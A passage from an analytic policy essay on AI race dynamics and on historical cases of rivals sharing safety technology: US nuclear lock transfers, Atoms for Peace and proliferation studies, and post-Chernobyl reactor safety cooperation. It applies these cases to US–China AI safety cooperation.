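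Bostrom reasons that openness may also speed up capabilities more than safety, because researchers would publish much of their safety work anyway. He weighs these dangers against a political benefit, which is that openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise advanced AI. A government that fears domination by its rival more than an accident might accept considerable extra danger for that benefit. But risk compensation is a reason to qualify his more favourable view of sharing safety techniques, at least between states that are still holding back their strongest systems.

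### Races without a finish line

A race with a single winner gives each side the strongest reason to take risks with safety, but AI may not have been that kind of race so far. Chinese developers have stayed some months behind American ones for years, and each new frontier model has given its developer only a temporary advantage. That could change if an AI system became able to improve itself quickly or gave its owner a decisive military advantage, but a government doesn't have to assume that the next release will decide the race.

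*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses a race with no finish line. Two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, it risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. The firms weigh that risk against the profit from greater capability.

The result depends on four quantities. One firm's progress raises its own profits at rate *α* and lowers its rival's at rate *β*. Safety research advances at speed *g*, as a fraction of the fastest speed at which a firm can develop AI. The effective hazard, *λ*, summarises how dangerous it is to race ahead of safety research.

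- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms can't sustain a steady, safe pace, and they race.
- If *λ* lies between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and pacing are stable.
- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is stable and unrestrained racing isn't.

If *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety research advances at nine-tenths of the maximum speed instead of half, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. So when the hazard is constant, faster safety research makes restraint possible at a much lower level of danger.

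In this game, by contrast, the leader may pause, or hold at the limit of what is safe, while the follower races to catch up. Once the follower does, both advance at the pace of safety research. But if safety research is too far behind, the leader may never find it worthwhile to wait.

When the danger lies between the two boundaries, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. In an example with *λ* = 0.9, slowing down and letting the rival catch up is worth 0.3396 to the leader if the rival then keeps racing, while racing immediately is worth 0.3448. The leader therefore races, although both firms would do better if both kept to a safe pace.

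Two rival states can both keep holding back under a simple rule: each holds back as long as the other always has, and both race forever after any breach. This rule has the main features of a shared norm. Experts who persuade both governments that restraint is mutual could therefore change the result without changing the technology or the lead.

This is a reason to want more information about a rival, since each side can use it to check whether the other is keeping its promise. In the 2013 game, information usually increased the danger because it let teams see when a gamble could decide the race. Fudenberg and Koh find that if the danger is moderate, firms can sustain a safe pace only when the delay between building a system internally and releasing it is short enough, because a long delay lets a cheat build a large lead before anyone notices. If the danger is high enough, firms keep to the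 safe pace however long the delay.

The players in this analysis are companies that maximise profit, although Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Governments also care about military power and prestige, and their threats to race for ever may not be believable when new leaders take office. Neither side in the game can speed up safety research.

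Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, put states in the game directly and restored the single winner. Two states choose whether to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance, or to pause. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and a catastrophe can be worse than losing to the rival. There are four possible results:

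- Both states pause because they fear catastrophe so much.
- Both race, even though they know the danger.
- Both would prefer a joint pause but can't trust each other to keep it.
- The leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it.

A race with no prospect of a pause is most likely when the two states are nearly level. Even then, both can prefer to pause if their leaders fear a catastrophe enough. Pausing is also easier when the winner would gain a smaller advantage, or when there is moderate doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

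*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if they found falling behind a rival unacceptable. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence in 2025. The 15 per cent figure comes from surveys of expert opinion. The evidence that fear of catastrophe is growing relies heavily on open letters and opinion polls, which are a poor guide to what leaders in Washington and Beijing would do.

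### How expensive caution is, and who bears the harm

The 2013 game assumes that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit, and this assumption matters as much as the size of the lead. If each unit of safety reduced speed by only half a unit, the follower would have to give up twice as much safety to close a given gap, so gambling would be less attractive. With a lead of 0.2 and hostility of 0.8, the leader's safety would rise from 0.25 back to 0.5, exactly offsetting the effect of halving the lead from 0.4.

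Some precautions may barely hold a developer back, because customers want reliable products and a developer suffers from its own failures. A bank, for example, is unlikely to buy an AI agent that sometimes deletes its records. Other precautions clearly do hold a developer back, such as delaying a release for tests or withholding a capability that customers would pay for. A rival's progress should put more pressure on developers to relax the second kind.

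Most of these games also treat each competitor as a single decision-maker. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race between two identical players but acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may also be taking part. This matters because in the 2013 game, how careful the leader is depends on its lead over the second-place team, wherever that team is based. Every frontier model since 2023 has come from an American company, so the leader's closest competitor has often been American too. A Chinese developer's rise from sixth place to third may therefore have no effect on the leader's caution.

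A distant rival can limit the leader's safety as much as a close one if it is much more afraid of losing. For example, an American rival that is 0.1 behind with hostility of 0.2 and a Chinese rival that is 0.4 behind with hostility of 0.8 both limit the leader's safety to 0.5. If the Chinese rival closes half its gap, the limit falls to 0.25. A government that blames China for its companies' haste should therefore first check how much of the pressure comes from competitors at home.

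A disaster may also harm the two sides unequally. Suppose the follower's government expects to survive one fairly well and values it at 0.1 instead of 0. In the original example, with a lead of 0.4 and hostility of 0.8, the leader's safety drops from 0.5 to 0.45 because the follower is now more willing to take risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that autocracies may mind disasters less than democracies do, and find that a democracy facing such a rival would cut its own precautions. Their evidence is that democracies take more care to avoid casualties in war, which doesn't establish how either kind of government would treat an AI accident.

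The loser of a race can also cause a disaster. An anthrax leak from a Soviet biological weapons laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed more than 100 people and brought the Soviet Union no advantage, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. A developer in second place also tests and deploys its systems, so each state that acquires a dangerous capability is another possible source of accidents. One state's precautions therefore remove only part of the danger. The more the eventual loser adds to the risk, the less protection each state gets from its own precautions, so both take fewer.

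## What happened when the United States shared nuclear safety devices with its rivals?

A state that could suffer from an accident in a rival's arsenal has a reason to help the rival prevent one. In four cases, the United States considered helping another state with devices that stop a nuclear weapon from going off by accident or without permission. It told the Soviet Union about them in the early 1960s and worked on warhead safety with Russia from 1994. China and Pakistan received no American help with the locks on their weapons. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared the four cases in *Keep your enemies safer* (*European Journal of International Relations*, 2024), using archives and 20 interviews. He argues that the complexity of the devices and the level of trust between the two sides' weapons scientists explain the difference better than Washington's wish to help.

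### From combination locks to sealed warheads

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that prevents anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States developed it because its allies had access to American bombs. Around 1960, inspectors in Europe found German and Turkish pilots sitting on runways in aircraft loaded with these bombs. The only American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the sentry at the German airfield said he would shoot a pilot who tried to take off without permission, Harold Agnew, a physicist who later directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

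*Document Library*, President and the Bomb's list of official papers on nuclear command, dates the presidential memorandum on locks for NATO weapons to June 1962. Another memorandum gave the lock project the highest national priority in March 1963.

Some of the first locks were three-digit combination locks that blocked an electrical circuit or the space a firing part had to enter. The next type was an electrical switch with a four-digit code. These locks were easy to understand, and a competent engineer could build a version of them. But a thief with tools and time might wire around a lock that sat outside the warhead's main workings.

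Engineers at the Livermore weapons laboratory therefore tried to make the weapon ruin itself if anyone tampered with it, and by 1964 they had shown that this could work. Later designs buried the lock deep inside the warhead. According to the website Nuclear Weapon Archive, successive types of lock moved from four-digit codes to six and then twelve digits, and later ones shut down after too many wrong guesses. Because such a lock is part of the warhead's design, an engineer who explained it fully might have to reveal how the warhead works and how someone could defeat the lock.

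An environmental sensing device keeps a weapon from arming unless it has gone through the conditions its designers expected. For a missile warhead, these are strong acceleration, then free fall, then deceleration. A fire or a crash is unlikely to reproduce that sequence, and a thief would need the missile as well as the warhead. But the designer of the device has to know the weapon and its flight in detail.

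The United States was slow to install locks even on its own nuclear weapons. When two NATO members quarrelled in 1974, the defence secretary learned that many of the American tactical weapons in the region had no locks. The military took two more years to finish installing them. In 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks.

### The Soviet Union learns of the idea

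In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's chief lawyer, described the new locks in a public speech at the University of Michigan. The Cuban missile crisis had ended less than two months earlier, and American forces had fitted the locks to only some of their own weapons. The subject came up again in 1963 at a meeting of Pugwash, an international network of scientists and public figures who meet informally to reduce the risk of war.

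Ding treats the code lock for nuclear weapons as a successful transfer of a simple technology. Soviet engineers who heard that a bomb could have a code lock already knew the most useful part, so the United States didn't have to share any drawings. The transfer worked even though American and Soviet weapons scientists hardly knew each other at the time.

It is much less clear what the Soviet Union did with the information. Soviet missiles later had coded blocking devices, but the public evidence does not establish that the idea came from the Americans. Soviet leaders had their own strong motive for installing them, because the Communist Party distrusted its generals and for years kept warheads in the custody of the security police. That distrust could explain the devices just as well as American influence could. The Cuban missile crisis might also have made both governments more careful at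 the same time.

### Russian and American designers work together

Sharing complex devices required a different relationship, which American and Soviet laboratories began to build before the Cold War ended. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the two countries held one nuclear test in Nevada in August and another at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, in September. Scientists from each side took their own instruments to the other's test site and measured the explosion there. The official purpose was to compare ways of checking a treaty limit on the size of tests, but the experiment also required people who had spent their careers designing weapons against each other to solve practical problems together.

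These contacts outlasted the Soviet Union. In December 1994 the United States and Russia signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement, which let their laboratories share unclassified work on preventing accidents and unauthorised use. The exchange continued until 2007. Ding considers it a successful collaboration on complex technology and credits the trust that scientists had built since the joint tests. The scientists had learned to discuss a warhead's safety without revealing its design.

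Russia's shortage of money and its experience with nuclear testing also favoured cooperation. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Siegfried Hecker (2026) describes the Russian weapons complex of the early 1990s as dispirited and desperately short of money, while American programmes were paying to keep it secure. Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and helped start the work with the Russians. He also says the two sides dealt with each other as peers. The United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, so each had experience the other lacked. China had carried out only 45 or 46 and had less knowledge to offer in return.

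### China asks and Washington refuses

China had asked for help with the locks (PALs) in the early 1980s. Agnew, who had by then left Los Alamos, brought the request home after becoming the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. Hecker reports that officials at the US Department of Energy refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. That reading was questionable, because the treaty forbids helping states without nuclear weapons to make them, and it classes China as a nuclear-weapon state because China tested a bomb before 1967. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted.

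The request fits Ding's theory well. It shows that the Chinese already knew about coded locks, despite little contact between Chinese and American weapons scientists, and wanted help making them.

Between 1990 and 1999 American scientists made nine visits to Chinese nuclear sites, and their hosts again brought up the locks. Hecker, who went twice in 1994, and his colleagues concluded that China had built its warheads to be reliable and depended on careful handling to keep them safe. A warhead is "one-point safe" if an accidental detonation at a single point in its conventional explosive would produce no significant nuclear yield. The Chinese warheads did not seem to meet this standard or to use explosives that resist shock and fire. The Chinese scientists told Hecker that they wanted to cooperate on designing safer weapons.

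Hecker recommended this to Washington as one of four areas for joint work, but the State Department limited the programme to non-proliferation and safeguards (measuring and guarding nuclear material). Officials from six parts of the government supervised the laboratories' dealings with China, and most of Washington worried about spying and about China's possible links to Pakistani and North Korean weapons programmes. The Americans soon lost their close ties with the Chinese weapons designers. The best chance to share complex devices had therefore probably passed before the scandal that people usually blame.

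That scandal came in 1999, when a committee of the House of Representatives under Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen the designs of America's most advanced warheads, and newspapers focused on a suspected leak at Los Alamos. An expert panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained classified information through espionage, but thought China had more likely used it to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also urged the government to assess how scientific contacts affected safety as well as secrecy. Members of Congress ignored this advice, according to Hecker, and the exchanges between weapons laboratories stopped.

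China then broke off contact as well. When the Bush administration tried to revive the programme, General Qian Shaojun, a senior official in China's nuclear weapons programme, required a letter from the Americans stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both sides. Linton Brooks, who ran the American weapons complex, could get agreement only on the first point. Hecker learned that the Cox Report had humiliated the Chinese weapons scientists, whose own families and friends seemed to believe their achievements were stolen.

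Each side had reason to suspect the other. Agnew brought rock samples home from Lop Nur so that Los Alamos could study how the ground there carried the shock of an explosion. Three of the five Americans who visited the site in 1990 worked in intelligence analysis, and Hecker says the Chinese knew it. In October 1994, the Chinese weapons academy conducted a nuclear test while it was hosting Hecker's delegation, and did not tell its guests. Hui Zhang, a Harvard researcher whose history of Chinese testing Hecker cites, found that the test helped China develop warheads small enough for one missile to carry several.

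China may have obtained help elsewhere. In a 1994 proposal to Washington, Hecker speculated that Russia had already helped China with PALs. In July 1996 China also claimed to have tested a device containing the safer kind of explosive. If both accounts are right, the American refusal to help at most delayed some Chinese safety measures, and the United States lost a chance to learn what they were.

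### Where cooperation with China continued

Civilian cooperation lasted longer. At a 2005 demonstration near Beijing, American and Chinese specialists showed methods for guarding nuclear material. Before the 2008 Olympics they improved security at 11 facilities holding radioactive sources. The two countries also built a nuclear security training centre in Beijing, which opened in 2016.

Some of the joint work was technically difficult. Pomper and Dalnoki-Veress's *The Little Known Success Story of U.S.-China Nuclear Security Cooperation* describes a project to convert small Chinese-built research reactors so that they no longer ran on weapons-grade uranium. American, Chinese and Nigerian scientists redesigned the fuel of a reactor in Nigeria, cutting the share of the fissile isotope uranium-235 from 90 to 13 per cent without losing performance. The new core had to hold almost ten times as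 much uranium. They completed the conversion in 2018, a year after a similar one in Ghana.

Such work presumably needed much tacit knowledge, which people cannot fully write down and pass on mainly by working together. It succeeded even though relations between the weapons laboratories had never recovered. Research reactors contain fewer secrets than warheads, so fear of leaks may have been a bigger obstacle with China than technical difficulty.

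Contact sometimes changed what Chinese experts saw as the danger. In 2004 Hecker's colleagues in China told him that nuclear terrorism was mainly a foreign problem. They agreed that China should prepare for it only after several visits and workshops. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes how such meetings between Stanford University and Chinese nuclear experts continued from 2014 to 2020, with better security against terrorists as a main topic. The Chinese experts' change of view resembles the complex learning that Nye found between the superpowers.

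Nobody outside China can say how far the improvements reached its weapons. Hecker writes that the Americans are not sure how much the military complex adopted, because they had lost direct contact with it. He also says he believes that cooperation greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites, because the civilian institutes passed on what they had learned. He knows many of the people involved, but he could no longer inspect the sites himself.

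### Pakistan fears a hidden switch

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials feared that extremists might seize one, so they had a strong reason to offer Pakistan the locks. But the two countries' weapons scientists had almost no history of working together. By then, an effective lock also had to fit the inside of a particular warhead, so Pakistan would have had to show the United States how its weapons worked.

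David Sanger and William Broad reported in the *New York Times* in 2007 that Pakistani officials also suspected that American equipment might contain a secret "kill switch" to disable their weapons. The United States did not supply PALs. It paid for help such as helicopters, night-vision goggles and training, which could protect a base without revealing a warhead's design.

American officials also objected that Pakistan is not a nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which made the legal case against helping it stronger than the case against helping China. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, says some policymakers also worried that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it had better control over their launch. This is an example of risk compensation, in which safer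 technology leads to riskier behaviour, and it also appears in models of technology races.

### Was it trust or motive?

Ding's explanation can be set out by comparing what each recipient needed with how well the scientists knew each other.

| Case | What the recipient needed | Contact between weapons scientists | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–1963 | The idea of a coded lock | A few informal meetings | The Americans shared the idea; Soviet use of it is uncertain |
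| China, 1990–1999 | Know-how for locks built into warheads | Nine American visits, under growing restrictions | No American help with the locks |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Know-how for locks built into warheads | Almost none | No locks, but other security aid |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Know-how for making complex warheads safer | Close work since the 1988 tests | Thirteen years of exchange |

The older account of such transfers focuses on motives, holding that a state helps its rival only when it fears an accident more than it fears making the rival stronger. Ding objects that Washington also had good reasons to help China and Pakistan, yet did not supply the locks. Motives alone therefore cannot explain why some transfers happened and others did not. His theory adds that a complex device can pass between rivals only if each trusts the other with sensitive information. The giver fears that its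 explanations will help the rival build better weapons or defeat American locks, while the receiver fears that the giver will learn where its weapons are and how to disable them.

Officials' fear that the locks would lead Pakistan to deploy its weapons in riskier ways is still hard to dismiss, because it was based on a similar experience in the United States. American commanders resisted the locks for a long time, and accepted them partly because a locked weapon could be moved out of its depot in a crisis with little danger of misuse. Spreading weapons out made them harder for an enemy to destroy, which could reduce the temptation to strike first, but it also put more of them on the road.

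Hecker's account suggests a change to Ding's theory. Personal trust looks necessary for sharing complex devices, but the Chinese case shows that politicians can make it useless. By the early 1990s American and Chinese weapons scientists had exchanged visits for a decade and seem to have got on well, but their governments, which decided what they could discuss, did not trust each other. In 1994 Yang Fujia, the Chinese physicist who had arranged many of the visits, advised Hecker to come either as a scientist or as an official, with "no mixing". Keeping the roles separate worked for seminars on basic physics, but it could not work for weapons safety, which needs official permission on both sides.

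### How far the four cases can be trusted

Four cases are too few to isolate why sharing succeeded or failed. Only one case involves a simple technology, and it coincided with the Cuban Missile Crisis. The one success with complex technology involved Russia, a former superpower that needed money. Ding's theory fits all four cases, but so might the theory that Washington shares safety technology with rivals it regards as equals. In every case, the United States decided whether to share, so the study cannot show whether another country would have behaved the same way.

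The successes also meet different standards. The Soviet case counts because Americans described an idea, regardless of what the Soviet Union did with it. By that standard, the Chinese case would be a success too, since Chinese scientists knew about PALs by the early 1980s. A stricter standard would be whether the recipient's weapons became safer, but there is little public evidence on that from any of the four countries.

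All four recipients already had nuclear weapons, so the cases are evidence about how safety techniques spread between states that have a dangerous capability, but not about whether giving a state that capability makes it more careful. No shared norm followed either. The two superpowers may both have locked their weapons, but neither treated an unlocked weapon on the other side as a breach of any norm.

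Even exchanges about safety can increase a rival's capability. Hecker argues that Chinese visitors to American laboratories cared less about particular secrets than about how Americans organised research, which would stay useful for longer. China's weapons academy later rebuilt itself on the American model, with powerful computers, modern experimental facilities and its own graduate school. It learned much of this from published descriptions and from scientists who returned after studying in the West, so the safety exchanges explain only a small part of the change. But people who work together closely enough to share tacit knowledge cannot easily limit what they share to safety.

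### A permissive action link for AI?

Several American officials and experts have proposed a similar approach to AI. Jason Matheny, who served on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and later led RAND, has called for an AI equivalent of the PAL. The commission's final report in 2021 recommended features that would stop unauthorised people from using or reprogramming autonomous weapons. The comparison with the PAL is close for these weapons, because a state owns the machine, wants to control who can fire it and can put a lock inside.

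The comparison with permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks on nuclear weapons, is weaker for AI models. A company that controls access to its model can refuse service, much as a lock does, but people who download an open-weight model can tamper with its safeguards. A PAL is also designed to stop unauthorised people, so it would not help if an authorised user gave a sensible order and the system did something else. The environmental sensing device is a better comparison for that problem, because it blocks the weapon when conditions differ from those its designers expected, whoever gave the order. But designers know a missile's path in advance, and they can't list every situation that a general-purpose AI system will meet.

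A nuclear lock also adds nothing to the force of the explosion, whereas many AI safety techniques make a system more useful. RAND gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce answers that would score well. The method can train a model to refuse dangerous requests or to repeat Communist Party ideology. Sheehan also concedes that testing for a dangerous capability can help a developer build it. Research into how models work internally is meant to make them safer, but in a few cases it has suggested more efficient designs, which would be especially valuable to a rival short of advanced chips.

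RAND concludes that Washington should meet Chinese experts early and mostly avoid technical subjects. It argues that earlier contact helped the United States cooperate with the Soviet Union on permissive action links (PALs), and that a lack of contact hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan. The Russian exchange of the 1990s supports this argument, but McNaughton's speech does not, because it required no relationship. China and the United States were also already in contact by the time their exchanges failed. The four cases better support the conclusion that governments can publish simple safety ideas at once, and need long relationships only for techniques that depend on secrets or practice.

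Many AI safety ideas belong in the first group. "Test a model for help with biological weapons before releasing it" is as easy to understand as "put a code lock on the bomb". AI researchers also publish methods and code in far more detail than weapons designers could, so a laboratory can often copy a technique without meeting its inventors. Joint testing of unreleased models is harder because it exposes what each side's models can do.

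Protecting a model's parameters from theft is more like the later locks. An American company that explained its security to a Chinese one would be telling a possible thief which defences to get past, and a Chinese company that accepted American security software might fear that it contained a hidden switch, as Pakistan did. Scientists could reduce such fears by working together on less sensitive problems first. But in the Russian case, six years passed between the joint nuclear tests and the agreement on warhead safety, and AI developers will replace their best models many times in that period.

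Chinese and American specialists already have some contact. Simon Thorpe, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, describes a meeting in July 2026 at the jointly built centre in Beijing, held while official channels on nuclear security were down. The specialists agreed that humans must stay involved in every decision that AI supports inside nuclear facilities, but they were unofficial delegates and could not commit either government. The rule they endorsed is simple, like the first locks, and either country could adopt it without learning anything secret from the other.

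The United States can also learn from China. RAND noted in January 2025 that all three of China's existing AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, while Americans were still discussing how to design such a system. Chinese officials could describe what had worked without revealing how to build a better model.

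## Did wider access to nuclear power and biotechnology create rules that rivals kept?

The states that wanted American nuclear locks already had the bomb. Nuclear power and genetic engineering are a better test of whether the spread of a technology leads to shared rules, because both spread to rivals and to dozens of other countries. Governments, engineers and scientists wrote rules to keep these technologies safe or peaceful. Some rules have lasted for decades, but the Soviet Union secretly broke one for almost 20 years.

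### Reactors in exchange for inspection

From 1946 to 1954, American law barred the government from sharing nuclear technology, even with allies. Acton calls this strategy "develop and deny" in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*. The strategy didn't stop the Soviet Union from testing a bomb in 1949 or Britain from testing one in 1952.

In his Atoms for Peace speech to the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed an international agency that would collect nuclear material from the countries that had it and put it to peaceful use. Congress changed the law the next year, and the United States began to sell reactors on condition that buyers used them peacefully and accepted monitoring. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna in 1957, with both the United States and the Soviet Union as members.

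The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned this exchange into a general rule. States without nuclear weapons promised not to make them and to let the IAEA inspect all their peaceful nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognised their right to nuclear energy and committed every party to helping spread the technology. The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 did not have to accept inspection.

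Inspectors can detect missing uranium and plutonium because the amount of each isotope stays the same outside a reactor, so what enters a plant must equal what leaves it plus what remains. If a plant's records show 300 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched fuel and inspectors find only 275, the missing 25 kilograms is about the amount the IAEA treats as possibly enough for a bomb. Measurements are never exact and inspectors can check only a sample, so they can give statistical confidence but not certainty. They also can't stop a government from taking the material. Acton notes that people often compare the system to a burglar alarm, since it deters theft by threatening to expose it early. AI models have no equivalent of this accounting, because copying a model's parameters leaves the original in place.

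The exchange of technology for inspection explains why many states accepted the rule, but less about why the superpowers agreed on it. According to a historians' forum that H-Diplo/ISSF published in 2015, the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to prevent proliferation out of self-interest. Both wanted to keep the number of nuclear states small. Moscow also used fuel supplies and inspections to control its allies' nuclear programmes, much as Washington did.

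In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), Gheorghe attributes the later slowdown in proliferation to this cooperation between great powers. By her count, seven states acquired nuclear weapons in the early Cold War and only two in the late Cold War. Between the end of the Cold War and 2014, one state acquired them and another gave them up. She predicts that proliferation will increase as power spreads among more states and they find it harder to regulate the nuclear market together. In *Toward a More Proliferated World?*, the Center for a New American Security also expects American rivalry with Russia and China to hinder such cooperation.

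The suppliers' rules became stricter after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. The main exporters, including the Soviet Union, formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1978 the United States made its exports conditional on inspection of all the buyer's nuclear facilities, and the group adopted the same condition in 1992.

That condition later became an obstacle for the United States, which wanted closer ties with India, partly as a counterweight to China. In 2008 Washington persuaded the group to exempt India, which had never joined the treaty. China then agreed to build two more reactors in Pakistan, which had not joined either. American officials objected that the sale broke the group's rules, and China replied that an agreement made before it joined the group in 2004 already covered the reactors. Both rivals had put an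 ally or partner ahead of the rule, but Washington sought an exemption and Beijing offered an excuse instead of ignoring it. Each government evidently expected the other to follow the rule and to complain about a breach. The suppliers' rule comes close to being a shared norm, although it restrains only what the two countries sell to others and doesn't require either to give up weapons.

### Did peaceful help spread the bomb?

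Selling reactors might have spread nuclear weapons faster than inspections could contain them. A nuclear power programme trains physicists and engineers, and its reactors produce plutonium. It also gives a government an innocent reason to buy equipment for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, and Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty helps justify such purchases.

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received peaceful help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to build a bomb, especially if they also faced a security threat. The effect appeared even for help that seemed harmless, such as training scientists. His book *Atomic Assistance* (2012) separated the agreements by type and linked those on nuclear power to weapons programmes too.

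Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found a similar problem with aid from the IAEA, which also inspects nuclear programmes. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), they reported that states were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons if the agency had given them technical help with the fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to handling spent fuel. This help may therefore have made some weapons programmes easier.

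It is hard in both studies to separate the effect of the help from the reasons countries received it. Fuhrmann also found that suppliers mostly helped allies, fellow democracies and the enemies of their enemies. A country with powerful enemies already has reason to want a bomb, so some recipients might have started weapons programmes without any help. Adjusting for past disputes and alliances doesn't fully solve this problem, because researchers can't measure how frightened a government was.

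Scholars also disagree about which kind of help matters. Matthew Kroenig was one of four critics who answered Fuhrmann in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2010). In his own book, *Exporting the Bomb*, he blames a narrower group of transfers, namely bomb designs and the technology for enriching uranium or separating plutonium.

Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, studied power reactors rather than agreements and found 28 countries that had built, started or inherited power reactors by 2009 and never pursued nuclear weapons. From 1954 to 2000, a country with a working power reactor had a 0.17 per cent chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, compared with 0.25 per cent for a country without one. The result reverses if reactors under construction are also counted. The chance is then 0.51 per cent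 for countries with a reactor working or under construction and 0.20 per cent for the rest.

Those percentages represent only about 15 weapons programmes, so a single case can change the result. Excluding Iran, which had suspended work on its reactor when its weapons programme began, makes the estimated effect somewhat smaller and no longer close to statistical significance. After Miller allowed for wealth and industry, countries with a nuclear energy programme had 40 per cent higher odds of pursuing weapons, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Industrial capacity raised the odds about sevenfold. Having an energy programme also made little difference to whether countries that sought the bomb got it. Four of the nine with a programme succeeded, as did three of the eight without one.

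Miller gives two reasons why reactors might restrain a government that could use them to build a bomb. Reactors attract inspectors and foreign spies, so a weapons programme is harder to hide. They also make a country more vulnerable to sanctions, because few countries make the fuel. When Miller wrote, 31 countries ran power reactors, but only 12 made fuel for the most common type. In the 1970s, the United States tried to block sales of the most sensitive equipment to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, or to attach stricter safeguards to those sales, and it fully or partly succeeded.

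Inspections of Iraq's known nuclear sites revealed little about its hidden ones. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it secretly worked on enriching uranium after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. In 1983 the CIA saw no weapons programme and thought Iraq could build a bomb by the 1990s only if a foreign country soon sold it a large reactor. By the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq was probably only a few years from building a basic weapon.

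The two main studies conflict less than their titles suggest. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements about nuclear power but never began to build a power reactor. These countries could gain knowledge and training without the dependence on foreign fuel that Miller thinks restrains governments. If Fuhrmann and Miller are both right, the spread of know-how made bombs easier to build, while reliance on foreign suppliers made governments less willing to build them. A supplier's influence lasted only while it had something to withhold, as theories of conditional access would predict.

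### Chernobyl and the safety of reactors

Rules against diverting uranium did little to prevent reactor accidents. The Soviet Union connected its first power reactor to the grid in 1954, and the United States opened its first full-scale nuclear power station in 1957. For the next 30 years both countries risked a reactor accident, but their operators had no common organisation for learning from each other's mistakes.

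On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a test. The Soviet government said nothing in public for two days, until after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. In August a Soviet delegation gave foreign experts in Vienna a long and unexpectedly frank account, although it put too much of the blame on the operators rather than the reactor's design. In September governments adopted two conventions, one on giving early notice of nuclear accidents and the other on helping after them.

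The companies and ministries that ran reactors went further. Walter Marshall, who headed Britain's electricity generating board, led an effort to bring together operators from both sides of the Iron Curtain. The operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in May 1989, six months before the Berlin Wall fell. Members report their incidents to one another and send engineers to review one another's plants. The reviews are confidential, which encourages frankness but makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well they work.

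The model came partly from the United States, where nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. They feared that another accident at any company's reactor would turn the public against all of them. Operators everywhere had the same fear after Chernobyl, and Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum the following year.

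Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Each member reports regularly on the safety of its nuclear power plants and answers questions from the others, but there is no penalty for a poor answer.

The accident explains the timing of these changes better than access does. Both sides had owned reactors for decades, which gave them a reason to cooperate, but the accident made cooperation urgent. It would have had less effect if only one side had run reactors. Other countries would still have feared the fallout, but their engineers would have had no similar plants to inspect or incidents to report.

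The accident also had to be visible to other countries. In 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at the Mayak plutonium plant in the Urals and contaminated a large area. The Soviet government hid the disaster until 1989. No international safety rule followed, although the superpowers already faced similar dangers. In 1986 fallout from Chernobyl reached Western Europe within days, and Mikhail Gorbachev was starting to allow more openness. Without that openness, the government might not have let Soviet operators join the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO).

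The new rules were weaker where safety was expensive. Rivals had agreed to review one another's reactors, but not to be bound by the results. Russia modified its Chernobyl-type reactors but kept several of them running for decades. Lithuania closed its two, the second in 2009, because the European Union had made closure a condition of membership. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, Switzerland proposed amending the convention to require countries to upgrade old plants as well as new ones. The United States and other countries opposed this, and in 2015 the members settled for a declaration with no legal force.

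### Laboratory rules after Asilomar

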